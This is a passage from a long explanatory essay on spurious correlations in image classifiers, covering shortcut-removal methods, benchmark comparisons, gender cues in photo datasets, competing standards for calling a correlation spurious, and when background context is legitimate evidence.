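However, only the labelled Waterbirds training set lacked birds on mismatched backgrounds. The first-stage pictures, which came from the same collections of birds and backgrounds, included many. To measure how much these pictures helped by themselves, Zaazou and Thomas used them to train CLIP to classify the birds directly, which raised worst-group accuracy to 71.4%. Much of the improvement therefore came from training on birds with random backgrounds, and the anchors added about 20 points.

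The developer must still know that the background is the problem and have some cut-out objects. With 50 cut-out birds, the method came within 3 points of its result with about 5,000. The method also helped on real photographs. When every car in the training set was on grass and every truck was on water, it raised worst-group accuracy by 30 points, even though its first-stage pictures included no trucks.

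The method made CLIP much worse at recognising scenes. Its accuracy fell from 93% to 0% for classrooms, from 92% to 1% for canyons and from 96% to 36% for cemeteries. That may not matter in a wildlife camera, but it would ruin a service meant to describe the whole picture. The method also can't separate features that belong to the same object, such as a person's hair colour and gender.

### Unlearning in models that answer questions

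A model that answers questions about pictures may report a nonexistent object because the setting suggests it. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tries to remove such associations from trained models. In the most successful version, a language model first suggests things that often appear with an object, and a detector looks for them in a collection of pictures. The researchers then form two sets:

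- The retain set has pictures of the object without its usual context.
- The forget set has pictures of the context without the object.

Further training rewards the model for answering "yes" when asked about the object in the retain set and penalises it for answering "yes" in the forget set. The penalty is larger when the model is still likely to answer "yes" compared with the original model.

On the researchers' own test, worst-group accuracy rose from 32.0% to 60.1% for LLaVA-1.6-7B, from 46.3% to 62.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 47.5% to 59.2% for Qwen3.5-9B. These are large gains, but each model still got roughly 40% of its worst group wrong.

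The training doesn't seem to have reduced false reports just by making LLaVA answer "no" more often. On a separate test where half the correct answers were "yes", it answered "yes" 37.3% of the time before the training and 48.1% afterwards, and accuracy rose from 67.2% to 98.1%.

The researchers also counted the answers that changed from right to wrong after retraining. These were fewer than 1% of LLaVA's answers on each of three tests. The exact counts are uncertain because two of the paper's tables give different accuracies for the retrained model on one of these tests (71.9% and 78.3%). All three tests concern the kind of mistake that the training targets, so they would probably not reveal a loss elsewhere, like CLIP's loss of scene recognition.

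### Removing one shortcut can expose another

Images often contain more than one shortcut. Li and colleagues found that reducing reliance on one can increase errors caused by another, even with methods designed to remove shortcuts. They named the problem after Whac-A-Mole, the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up.

The log-odds weights from the earlier examples show how this can happen. In UrbanCars, the scene and the accompanying object each have a weight of 2.94. Suppose the car itself is a 90% reliable cue, which gives it a weight of 2.20. The table gives the total weight for pictures in which the car points to the correct label. A negative total means the classifier gets the label wrong.

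| Picture | Uses all three cues | Ignores the scene | Ignores the scene and the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything matches | 8.09 | 5.14 | 2.20 |
| Only the scene conflicts | 2.20 | 5.14 | 2.20 |
| Only the object conflicts | 2.20 | −0.75 | 2.20 |
| Both conflict | −3.69 | −0.75 | 2.20 |

When the classifier stops using the scene, it starts to misclassify cars with an unusual object beside them. It gives the object the same weight as before, but the scene no longer cancels out the object's effect. A drop in accuracy for one group therefore doesn't by itself show that the classifier relies more on the other shortcut.

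Alavi proved that a simplified linear classifier follows this additive rule. Ignoring more shortcuts never worsens the classifier's performance on the worst group, although it can worsen performance on other groups. The classifier doesn't have to ignore every shortcut, as long as the core feature outweighs those that remain.

Experiments with neural networks mostly agreed. Alavi added a watermark to a version of Waterbirds, so that both the watermark and the background helped predict the label. Training a network to ignore the background lowered its accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading, but raised its worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Training it to ignore both features raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

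The side effects can be much larger. Alavi added eight shortcuts to the cat and dog pictures and trained the network to ignore four of them. Accuracy then fell by 42.4 points on pictures where only some of the other four were misleading. This is a serious problem for a developer who has found only some of the shortcuts. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that the usual tests show whether a model avoids the known shortcuts, but not whether it uses relevant features instead.

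### Comparing the methods

Results from different papers are hard to compare, even when they use the same method and type of network. With standard training on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 63.7% in Sagawa and colleagues' tuned results and 74.9% in Kirichenko and colleagues'. Alavi compared several methods using the same type of pre-trained network and the same training setup. Two of the methods edit the training pictures, for example by swapping backgrounds, and train the network to give the same answer before and after the edit.

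| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.1% | 20.0% | 44.8% |
| Worst-group training | 86.3% | 80.5% | 87.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.2% | 86.9% | 89.9% |
| Exact edits | 94.0% | 94.1% | – |
| AI-generated edits | 80.0% | 72.0% | 42.8% |

Exact edits did best and need no group labels, but they are possible only because the pictures in Waterbirds and UrbanCars were pasted together from separate parts. A developer with ordinary photographs would probably need AI-generated edits, which did much worse. The AI system was good at using the classifier's mistakes to identify features it might be relying on, including the background in Waterbirds and gender in CelebA, but the editing was less reliable. On the pasted collections, only 14% to 43% of the edits that passed an automatic check changed the type of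 background.

Editing training pictures does more damage when it changes the object by mistake. In the version of Waterbirds with watermarks, Alavi trained a network to ignore only the background, and swapped the bird for one of the other kind in 5% of the training pictures without changing the label. Worst-group accuracy dropped from 93.4% to 63.4%.

The best method can also depend on the test. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared published results for 22 methods. Last-layer retraining was best on Waterbirds but second worst on NICO++, a collection of objects in varied settings. Across the methods, scores on these two tests were negatively correlated. The ranking on Waterbirds isn't stable either, since a different method comes first in another table in the same paper.

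One explanation is that the tests measure different things. Bell and colleagues trained one network in the standard way and another with more weight on small groups, then compared how well each predicted the labels in the worst group:

$$K = \log \frac{P(\text{labels} \mid \text{reweighted network})}{P(\text{labels} \mid \text{standard network})}$$

A high *K* means discouraging the shortcut helps a lot. It was 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds, but −0.47 for NICO++, where something other than a spurious correlation seems to cause most of the difficulty. A poor result on NICO++ is therefore weak evidence that a method fails to remove shortcuts. Bell and colleagues advise developers to measure *K* on their own images and choose a method that does well on a benchmark with a similar *K*. Measuring *K* requires group labels, so this approach can't help with a shortcut nobody has noticed.

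### Removing gender cues

Gender is harder to deal with than a background because so many parts of a picture correlate with it. Collecting equal numbers of pictures of men and women doesn't remove a model's gender bias, according to *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2018), which Meister, Zhao and colleagues cite in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*. Balancing the data this way also barely helped the captioning model that got snowboarders' genders wrong.

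Including equal numbers of men and women in a dataset does not balance the rest of the picture. If 300 of 500 men and 100 of 500 women are on sports fields, grass still predicts "man". The developer could also balance the number of men and women on sports fields, but the men might still be farther from the camera or in more active poses.

Meister and colleagues measured how widespread such cues are. They trained classifiers to distinguish pictures of people labelled male from pictures of people labelled female. The labels were based on how other people had perceived those pictured. They hid different parts of the pictures in both training and testing. The scores are AUCs expressed as percentages, so guessing gives 50%.

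| What the classifier received from COCO pictures | AUC |
|---|---|
| Whole picture | 93.4% |
| Person without the background | 92.7% |
| Person's silhouette | 74.8% |
| Background, with a rectangle covering the person | 70.8% |
| Only the rectangle's size and position | 58.0% |
| Only the picture's average red, green and blue | 58.0% |

Average colour may help predict gender because many of the men are on grassy sports fields, while many of the women appear in close-up. Meister and colleagues got similar results when they used gender-balanced data to repeat the experiments that hid the person or background. A classifier given only a list of the objects in each picture had an AUC of 75.4%.

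They also examined a method that trains one network to blank out the parts of a picture that reveal gender. Of the pixels it removed, 76.8% were in the background, and it blanked out about a fifth of the background on average, which could remove objects that a classifier is supposed to recognise. But the 76.8% is a share of pixels, so it doesn't show how much of the information about gender was in the background. The average person took up about 13% to 18% of a COCO picture, depending on the gender label. If people cover less than a fifth of a typical picture, removing pixels at random would take over 80% from the background, so the method probably targeted people to some extent.

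Meister and colleagues conclude that removing gender cues from these collections is largely infeasible. Their evidence supports this if the goal is a set of pictures that reveals nothing about gender, since even average colour predicts it with an AUC of 58%. But that is a weak cue, and, as they acknowledge, a detectable cue need not affect a classifier trained for another task. The same distinction between detecting a cue and relying on it applies to race in the medical networks.

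A developer can also reduce the effect of one cue without removing it from the pictures. Zaazou and Thomas trained classifiers to predict gender from pictures in which every woman was in a kitchen and every man was on a construction site. Their background method raised CLIP's worst-group accuracy from 5.3% to 74.7% when they tested it with the settings mixed. The person's clothes, hair and pose could still influence the answer. Removing the influence of every cue would be much harder, because the number of groups doubles with each additional yes-or-no feature.

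Meister and colleagues instead recommend using methods that take gender into account and reporting accuracy separately for each gender. One such method is to train a separate classifier for each gender. These classifiers can still use the objects and scenery they need, but someone has to record or guess each person's gender before choosing which one to use.

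## By what standards is a correlation called spurious?

Before using any of these methods, a developer has to decide which features the classifier should ignore. Researchers give different kinds of reasons for that decision, and Bell and Wang counted how often each kind appears.

They searched an academic database for papers on spurious correlations, spurious features and shortcuts, and found 713. From a random 200 they kept the 49 relevant ones and added 16 frequently cited papers from the bibliographies. Each of them coded these 65 papers separately, and together they agreed on a list of standards. They then applied the list to the other 513 papers, of which 222 were relevant, bringing the total to 287 papers.

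| Standard | A classifier should use only correlations that... | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisability | hold in new data | 126 | 44% |
| Relevance | are relevant to the task | 104 | 36% |
| Harmfulness | are not socially or ethically harmful | 80 | 28% |
| Human-likeness | a person would use for the same task | 53 | 18% |
| Causal definition | reflect cause and effect | 12 | 4% |

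The shares add up to more than 100% because a paper can use several standards. The papers cover language as well as images. Many never define "spurious" and mention a standard only to explain why the problem matters, so the counts show how common each reason is but don't measure whether it is a good one.

### Relevance

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* formalizes the relevance standard. A task maps some features of the input to a target, such as a label. A correlation between a feature and the target is spurious if the feature is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way.

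This standard fits what labels mean. "Cow" names an animal, so a classifier that would label an empty field "cow" is wrong even if nobody ever gives it such a picture. The standard can also be applied without knowing what pictures the classifier will later receive, and it covers perfect correlations, which a test on similar pictures can't detect.

The word "intended" is difficult to apply because what is relevant in a photograph depends on the task. Bell and Wang use the example of an ImageNet photograph of a person posing proudly with their catch, labelled "tench", a freshwater fish. ImageNet's 1,000 categories include "scuba diver" and "sturgeon" but not "angler" or "person", and each picture gets only one label, so only the fish is relevant. The person in the photograph might say it was about the catch and the day out. For a classifier that sorted photographs by activity, the pose would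 be relevant and the species of fish would hardly matter.

Relevance therefore depends on the task, but it isn't a matter of taste. Once a developer has chosen the label "tench", the angler's fingers are clearly irrelevant because they aren't part of the fish. The standard is harder to apply to a label like "wedding", which doesn't name an object with an outline.

### Generalisability

Under the generalisability standard, a correlation is spurious if it holds in the training data but not in the data the classifier is later used on. The advantage of this standard is that researchers can test for it by collecting new pictures and counting the classifier's mistakes, without first having to agree on, say, what makes something a cow.

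No correlation holds in every possible set of pictures. Even a cow's shape doesn't help a classifier recognize it in a close-up of its hide. Bell and Wang point out that if a correlation had to hold everywhere to count as genuine, all correlations would be spurious. Researchers therefore have to specify the conditions under which a correlation should hold, but they rarely do. A phrase like "real-world scenarios" leaves unclear whether the new pictures come from another city or another continent.

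Whether a correlation counts as spurious can depend on the choice of conditions. Suppose a classifier that uses only the animal's shape is always 93% accurate. The accuracy of the earlier rule, which answers "cow" for green ground, equals the share of animals in their usual setting. If that share stays between 94% and 98% wherever people use the classifier, the ground rule is always more accurate, and the link with grass generalises well enough to be useful. If the share falls to 80% in one country, the shape classifier is much more accurate there. A developer can't tell from the training pictures which will happen.

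A correlation can also generalise and still be useless, which may be true of the link between chest tubes and pneumothorax. Adding untreated patients to the test could expose the problem, but only someone who knows that the tube is a treatment would think to add them, and that person has already made a judgement about relevance.

### Human-likeness

Some researchers want a classifier to give the same answers as a person, and others also want it to reach them the same way. Both aims are reasonable. People write the labels, so how they recognise a cow is evidence of what "cow" means. Users may also find it easier to anticipate the mistakes of a classifier that works roughly as they do.

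Researchers have tested this most thoroughly for shape and texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 pictures that each combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People and networks sorted the pictures into 16 categories. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's and 22.1% of ResNet-50's matched the shape. Other researchers later developed ways to make networks rely more on shape.

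Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the finding. They point out that the textures also contained colour and fragments of shape, and covered the background as well as the object. People answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to focus on shape. A picture with conflicting cues also shows only which cue determines the classifier's answer, not how much the classifier needs each cue in an ordinary picture.

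They therefore removed one cue at a time from 800 ordinary photographs. They removed texture by smoothing away fine detail. They disrupted overall shape by cutting each picture into 9 large squares and shuffling them, and local shape by doing the same with 36 small squares. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept.

| | Texture removed | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted |
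|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 87% | 94% | 62% |
| CLIP | 95% | 96% | 76% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that ResNet-50 depends mainly on local shape and that newer training methods reduce this dependence. CLIP was the closest to people.

Their comparison also has a weakness, because shuffling 36 squares may destroy more useful information than smoothing does. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each edit reduced the differences between categories, and compared edits that did similar damage. In this comparison, all five networks of ResNet-50's general type lost more accuracy when texture was suppressed than when shape was.

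That seems to restore the original finding, but Jiang and colleagues also used different edits. They blurred the pictures to suppress texture and warped them to disrupt shape. In their preliminary test, before any matching for damage, four of the five networks already did worse on the blurred pictures. The choice of edits may therefore explain much of the disagreement. Blurring also removes some information about shape.

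Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, re-examined the pictures with conflicting cues and found that people often couldn't agree on what the textures were. They built a new test from clearer pictures and scored it differently. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.77 on the old test and 0.49 on the new one. Among versions of ResNet-50 trained in different ways, the more accurate ones tended to make more use of both shape and texture.

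Eight years after the original study, researchers still disagree about how much one of the most studied networks differs from people. A standard based on human-likeness is hard to apply without an agreed way to measure human-likeness.

It is also unclear whether using texture would be a fault. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on aerial and satellite images relied heavily on texture, which makes sense for telling fields from housing. Most of the medical networks they trained on colour images relied heavily on colour.

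The standard also assumes that everyone sees the same way and that machines should copy it. Bell and Wang note that most psychological research uses participants from Western, educated and rich societies, and that some findings about visual perception change when researchers test people elsewhere. Developers of medical classifiers often want their systems to outperform doctors. If a network detected a real sign of disease that no radiologist uses, the human-likeness standard would classify that sign as spurious.

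### Harmfulness

Researchers differ on what makes a correlation harmful. Some object to any use of a protected attribute such as race or gender. Others object only if using it leads to demeaning descriptions (a representational harm) or to more mistakes for one group than another.

Harmfulness is the only one of the five standards that depends directly on the consequences of a classifier's mistakes. A classifier that labels an empty bird feeder "hummingbird" and one that misses a patient's pneumonia may both be using irrelevant features, but the second mistake is far more serious.

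A correlation can be harmful even if it is real and stable. Bell and Wang give the example of software that detects abusive posts. Some minorities are frequent targets of online abuse, so a post that mentions them is more likely to be abusive. Software that relies on this correlation will also flag harmless posts by and about the same people.

They make a similar point about image generators that mostly draw women for "nurse" and men for "CEO". Most nurses worldwide are women and most chief executives of large US companies are men, but critics could still reasonably say that the pictures reinforce stereotypes. More accurate data wouldn't settle this dispute, which is about whether the pictures should reflect jobs as they are now or as they might be. The word "spurious" is misleading here because it suggests that the correlations are false, when the objection is to using them.

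### The causal standard

In statistics, a correlation is spurious when neither thing causes the other. The correlation between cows and grass arguably doesn't meet this definition, because farmers put cows on grass to eat it, which makes being a cow a cause of the green background.

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, apply the idea of cause to the classifier's answer instead. Let *Z* be the incidental feature, and let *X*(*z*) be the picture as it would have been if *Z* had the value *z* and nothing else had changed. A classifier *f* is counterfactually invariant to *Z* if

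$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$$

for all values *z* and *z'*. In other words, the same cow in the same pose should get the same answer on sand as on grass. The experiment that pasted portraits into a garage and a dress shop was an approximate test of this kind.

The definition doesn't depend on how many cows stand on grass in the training data, and it has a proven link to generalisation. Veitch and colleagues showed that, under certain assumptions about what causes what, the most accurate invariant classifier for the training data will also be the most accurate invariant classifier for new data in which only the non-causal link between *Z* and the label has changed.

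Ordinary datasets don't contain two versions of the same photograph, so developers can check only for statistical signs of invariance. The right sign depends on the causal structure. If the label causes the picture's features, the classifier's answers should be unrelated to the ground among cow pictures and, separately, among camel pictures. In some cases where the features cause the label, the answers should be unrelated to the ground across all the pictures.

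A classifier that correctly recognised every animal in the earlier collection of 1,000 cows and camels would classify 95% of the pictures on grass as cows, and 5% of those on sand. It would pass the first check and fail the second, so training it to pass the second would penalise correct answers. It isn't obvious which check to use, because the animal causes what appears in the photograph, but an annotator chooses the label by looking at the photograph. If *Z* is race or sex, the two checks are competing definitions of fairness, known as equalised odds and demographic parity.

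The equation also doesn't determine what *Z* should be. If *Z* is the animal, an invariant classifier has to ignore the animal, which would be reasonable if the task were to identify habitats. Veitch and colleagues accept this limitation, and informally describe a spurious correlation as dependence on something "an analyst thinks shouldn't matter".

A purely statistical definition that avoids that choice can be too broad. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on text classifiers, defines a correlation as spurious if an attribute changes the probability of a label. Taken literally, this would include the correlation between a cow's shape and the label "cow".

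Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, shows that such definitions also fail in the other direction. If "not" is equally common in good and bad restaurant reviews, the word alone doesn't predict whether a review is good. But adding it to "the pizza was delicious" reverses the meaning. Eisenstein concludes that no meaningful definition of spuriousness is possible without knowledge of the subject.

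Arjovsky and colleagues try to identify *Z* from the data. They divide the training data into environments, such as pictures from different countries, and look for features for which the same classifier is best in every environment. They tested the idea on coloured digits with two labels, one for low digits and one for high. The colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test. The digit matched the label 75% of the time throughout, because the researchers had purposely mislabelled a quarter of the images. A classifier trained on the pooled data would rely on the colour because it is more accurate than the digit in training, even though the digit's link with the label is the stable one.

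Someone still has to choose the environments. Two random halves of a dataset don't differ in any useful way, and Arjovsky and colleagues warn that dividing the data by an arbitrary variable can destroy the stable links. If cows stood on grass 95% of the time in every country, and camels on sand just as often, comparing countries would make the grass look as stable as the cow's shape. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) created suitable environments by deliberately varying the strength of correlations already known to be spurious. Stability doesn't guarantee good results either. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes a simple case in which the method prefers an invariant classifier that does worse on new data.

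### Four cases

The table applies the five standards to correlations from earlier sections, with counterfactual invariance as the causal standard. This assumes that the labels are meant to name the animal, the hair colour, the disease and the person's gender.

| Standard | Grass used for "cow" | Gender used for "blond" | Hospital marker used for "pneumonia" | Garage used for "man" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
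| Relevance | Spurious | Spurious | Spurious | Spurious |
| Generalisability | Depends on where the animals are | Depends on who is pictured | Spurious at a new hospital | Depends on the place and period |
| Human-likeness | Spurious if the animal is easy to see | Spurious | Spurious | Depends on how much people stereotype |
| Harmfulness | Usually acceptable | Disputed | Spurious | Spurious |
| Causal | Spurious | Spurious | Spurious | Spurious |

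The hospital marker is the easiest case. It has nothing to do with the lungs, radiologists don't use it to diagnose pneumonia, and relying on it could lead a hospital to miss disease. One could defend using it only in a classifier that stays at the same hospitals with the same mix of patients, and even then it would add little to what the doctors know.

Grass is irrelevant to whether an animal is a cow, but a classifier that uses it to identify cows seldom hurts anyone. Someone who cares only about harm could leave the classifier alone, while someone who cares about relevance would want to fix it.

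The correlation between blond hair and gender is harder to judge. Bell and Wang report that 95% of the blond people in the CelebA photographs are women, and they consider this correlation unlikely to cause much representational harm. But classifiers trained on these photographs also make far more mistakes about blond men, so whether the correlation is harmful depends on whether unequal mistakes about hair colour count as a harm. Whether it is spurious by a causal standard also depends on the definition. If women dye their hair blond more often than men do, gender is one of the causes of hair colour and a statistician wouldn't call the correlation spurious, though a classifier should still give the same answer for the same hair on a man and a woman.

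The standards conflict most over the correlation between garages and men. Where most mechanics are men, the correlation will hold in new pictures, and many people would make the same guess. But moving a woman into a garage doesn't change her gender, and a tagger that relies on the garage will make most of its mistakes about women.

The rows for relevance and causality are identical, but the two standards don't independently confirm each other, because whoever applies the causal standard has to choose which feature to vary and will normally choose one they already consider irrelevant.

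### Is it in the eye of the beholder?

Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness seems to be "in the eye of the beholder". Their survey shows that researchers give different reasons for calling a correlation spurious, but this alone doesn't establish the conclusion, because different reasons can lead to the same verdict, as they do for the hospital marker. Better evidence is that the verdict on the same pictures can change with the task, as it does when the waterbird pictures are to be sorted by habitat.

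Whether a correlation is spurious can depend on someone's purpose without being a matter of opinion. A gardener calls a plant a weed because of what he wants to grow, but he can still be wrong about whether it is choking the carrots. Once a hospital has decided that it wants to detect pneumonia in new patients, it can measure whether the marker helps, and a developer who expects the marker to work at other hospitals is mistaken.

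The developer, the customer and the woman in the garage may want different things from a tagger, whereas "beholder" suggests that only one person's view matters. Bell and Wang cite a proposal that people with different interests, including developers and users, should each help define the tests, which seems sensible.

Another objection to the word "spurious" is that it hides the choice of standard. If a developer says that a tagger should ignore garages because it would otherwise misgender female mechanics, other people can check how often that happens and argue about how much it matters. They can't do either if the developer says only that the correlation is spurious.

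## When is context legitimate evidence?

A developer who makes a classifier ignore grass in the background discards information, and models lose accuracy when objects appear on plain backgrounds. The best argument for letting classifiers use an object's surroundings is that people do so constantly.

### How people use a scene

Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982), in *Scene Perception*, tested 96 students with drawings of streets, kitchens and other settings. A student read the name of an object, such as "fire hydrant", and then saw a drawing for 150 milliseconds, too briefly to look at a second spot. A dot then marked where an object had been, and the student said whether it was the named one. In some drawings the object broke a rule of ordinary scenes. A hydrant might stand in a kitchen, sit on a mailbox, float in the air or dwarf a building. Students missed 24.9% of the objects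 in normal positions and 45.0% of those that broke a rule. They also took 31 milliseconds longer on the rule-breaking objects they did spot.

The 45% overstates the effect of an unsuitable setting, because it includes the floating and oversized objects. Biederman and colleagues also calculated a sensitivity score that accounts for false alarms, where 0 means guessing. The score was 1.70 for normal objects, 1.42 for objects whose only problem was being in the wrong kind of scene, and 0.61 for objects of the wrong size.

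Oliva and Torralba (2007), in *The role of context in object recognition*, report a general consensus that people detect objects faster and more accurately against a fitting background. Context helps most visibly when the object is small, partly hidden or camouflaged. In one of their pictures of a street, viewers take one blob for a car and another for a pedestrian, although the second is the same shape turned by 90 degrees. The street lets viewers identify a blob they couldn't have identified on its own, but it also makes them mistake a rotated car for a pedestrian.

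Not everyone accepted the consensus. Biederman's students knew the object's name before they saw the scene, so someone who glimpsed a kitchen could say "yes" to "frying pan" without having seen one. Students did make more false reports of objects that suited the scene. *Reciprocal semantic predictions drive categorization of scene contexts and objects* explains that the original analysis pooled the false alarms for suitable and unsuitable objects, which exaggerated how well people detect the suitable ones. The advantage of suitable scenes disappeared when Hollingworth controlled for such guessing in *Does consistent scene context facilitate object perception?* In one experiment, people did better with objects that didn't suit the scene.

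Newer experiments ask people to type an object's name after a brief look, so they can't be right just by guessing "yes". Lauer, Schmidt and Võ (2021), in *The role of contextual materials in object recognition*, report that in all the studies of this kind they cite, people named objects more accurately in suitable scenes, and say that response bias can't explain this. In their own experiment, the difference came mainly from unsuitable scenes, which lowered accuracy compared with a scrambled background. Suitable scenes did not significantly improve it (p = 0.07), though an earlier study by the same group had found both effects.

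It matters less for a classifier whether context improves perception or only guessing, since either can raise its accuracy. But people also learn about settings under better conditions than classifiers do. *Machine vision benefits from human contextual expectations* points out that people often watch an object leave a scene, which lets them learn what the object and the scene look like separately. A classifier trained on kitchens that always contain a microwave may not learn to tell the microwave from the kitchen. The human evidence is therefore a good reason to think context is useful, but a weaker reason to trust a classifier to use it.

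### Is habitat irrelevant to a waterbird?

A mallard counts as a waterbird because mallards live on and around water. Habitat is part of what "waterbird" means, so it is odd to stop a classifier from using water to predict that label.

Living near water is a fact about a species, while the background of a photograph shows only where one bird was at one moment. A mallard crossing a car park is still a waterbird, and a pigeon drinking from a lake is still a land bird. The background is therefore evidence of a bird's species but doesn't settle it. A birdwatcher who sees a distant silhouette swimming on a lake should take the lake into account, but has little need of it when the bill and feet are clearly visible.

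Using habitat to guess the kind of bird, as a birdwatcher might at first, can't improve a classifier's score on the Waterbirds test, because the test pictures show each kind of bird on land and on water equally often. A low score shows that a classifier would do badly if birds turned up in unusual places, but it doesn't measure how often they do.

### The break-even point

The earlier example with two cues can put a number on this. The animal's shape pointed to the right label in 85% of pictures, and the background in 95% of the training pictures. Let *q* be the share of pictures in which the background matches the label once people are using the classifier. A rule that follows the background is then right with probability *q*, so it is the better single guide only while

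$$q > 0.85$$

The developer rarely knows *q* in advance, but average accuracy depends only on its expected value. Suppose there is a 90% chance that *q* stays at 0.95 and a 10% chance that the classifier is used where the pairings are reversed and *q* is 0.05. The expected accuracy of the background rule is then 86%, slightly better than that of the shape. A developer who looked only at that average would accept a 10% chance of a classifier that is wrong 95% of the time.

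Choosing a single guide for every picture is also unnecessarily crude. Suppose the shape is right 99% of the time in the half of the pictures where the animal is clear, and 71% of the time in the other half, which again averages 85%. A classifier could follow the shape in the clear pictures and the background in the unclear ones. If the background is equally reliable in both halves, the results are:

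| Background matches the label (*q*) | Always follow the background | Always follow the shape | Follow the background only when the shape is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 85% | 97% |
| 85% | 85% | 85% | 92% |
| 71% | 71% | 85% | 85% |
| 50% | 50% | 85% | 74.5% |
| 5% | 5% | 85% | 52% |

The break-even point for using the background falls from 85% to 71%, and the mixed rule does better than either simple rule when the background is fairly reliable. It gets nearly all the clearly visible cows on sand right but every unclear one wrong, so its accuracy on mismatched pictures is about 50%.

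### When one mistake is worse than another

Every mistake counts equally in these figures. Suppose a camera that watches a railway line for cows records 10,000 dark shapes on the track, of which 100 are cows and the rest are shadows or rubbish. A rule that uses only the setting, and assumes that nothing on a railway is a cow, is right 99% of the time but misses all 100 cows. A detector that uses only the shape, and is right 95% of the time for both cows and other things, finds 95 of the cows but raises 495 false alarms.

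The setting rule is more accurate but useless for the job. If missing a cow is *c* times as bad as a false alarm, the total harm, measured in false alarms, is 100*c* for the setting rule and 5*c* + 495 for the detector. The detector is better when *c* exceeds about 5.2, and hitting a cow is surely more than five times as bad as slowing down for a shadow.

The detector should still take into account that its camera is pointed at a railway. When it reports a cow, the chance that one is there is 95 in 590, or 16%, because cows are rare on the line. The train driver should be given that figure, which is high enough to justify braking. It would be a mistake to report only the most probable label, which is "no cow".

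Biederman and colleagues made a similar point about people who interpret photographs. An observer often has time to check a false alarm but may never look again for a missed target. In their experiment, the errors caused by an unusual setting were mostly misses.

### The same dispute about language

Researchers who study text have argued about whether a model should use such cues at all. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take the strictest view. They argue that in a task that requires understanding language, every correlation between a single simple feature and a label is spurious. For two labels, a word *x* should leave both equally likely:

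$$P(y \mid x) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Their example is the word "amazing" in film reviews. It appears mostly in favourable ones, but negation or sarcasm can reverse its meaning, so a competent reader wouldn't judge a review by that word alone. They test for violations statistically, and the test is more sensitive for more common words. At a cut-off of two standard errors, a word would fail if 60 of 100 reviews containing it were favourable, or 5,100 of 10,000. (They used a stricter cut-off because they tested thousands of words.) By this standard, almost anything that appears often in a large collection of photographs would be spuriously correlated with something.

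But Gardner and colleagues limit the claim. They say that using the word "amazing" helps if the goal is to sort film reviews accurately, but is a distraction if the goal is to find out whether a machine understands how language expresses opinions. Applied to images, this is a good argument for testing a classifier on equal numbers of cows on grass and on sand, but a much weaker one for making a farm's cow counter ignore the field.

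Eisenstein argues that individual features will almost always correlate with labels, so the correlations alone can't show which features are harmful to rely on. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" might correlate with favourable reviews. We can easily imagine a reviewer who dislikes pizza, but not one who uses "amazing" as a complaint. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually keeps the review favourable, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it unfavourable. Recognising this difference between the two words requires knowledge of food and English.

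Eisenstein's distinction works well for pictures. Grass is like "pizza", because the share of cows that stand on it can change from place to place without changing what a cow is. He also says that swapping the actors' names in a review shouldn't change the verdict on the film, although some actors do appear in better films. Likewise, a classifier that ignores the grass will still predict "cow" more often for pictures of fields.

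Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, question whether balancing the data could ever remove all such correlations. Their example is a training set of four phrases, with "very good" and "not bad" labelled positive and "very bad" and "not good" labelled negative. Every word appears once with each label, but a model can still memorise the pairs, and will then misread "not very good". Balancing the pairs too would require a second copy of each phrase with the opposite label, leaving nothing to learn. For photographs, the equivalent would be to balance every combination of features, including the combinations that make up a cow.

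That is a sound objection to balancing everything, but developers seldom need to. A developer who balances cows and camels across grass and sand can still use the animals' own features to tell them apart, and knows enough about the task to stop there. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether an intermediate amount of balancing would work, and agree that balancing can remove some spurious correlations.

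Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that a model needs defaults. "Brasília" is a sensible answer to a question about Brazil's capital, even though it would have been wrong before 1960. Readers have to fill in what a text leaves out, just as Oliva and Torralba's viewers interpreted the blobs. When a model can't tell which default applies, Schwartz and Stanovsky would often prefer it to decline to answer or ask for more information. They gave a language model the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which doesn't reveal whether the writer was pleased. The model called it positive with 99.99% confidence.

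An image classifier could decline to label a picture whenever its cues disagree. In the original two-cue example, with the background right 95% of the time, it would label 81.5% of the pictures and get 99.1% of those right. This would help less with cows on sand, where the background is misleading. The classifier would decline to label 85% of them and mislabel the other 15%, because the cues would agree only when the shape was misleading too.

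### Sharpening a judgement or replacing it

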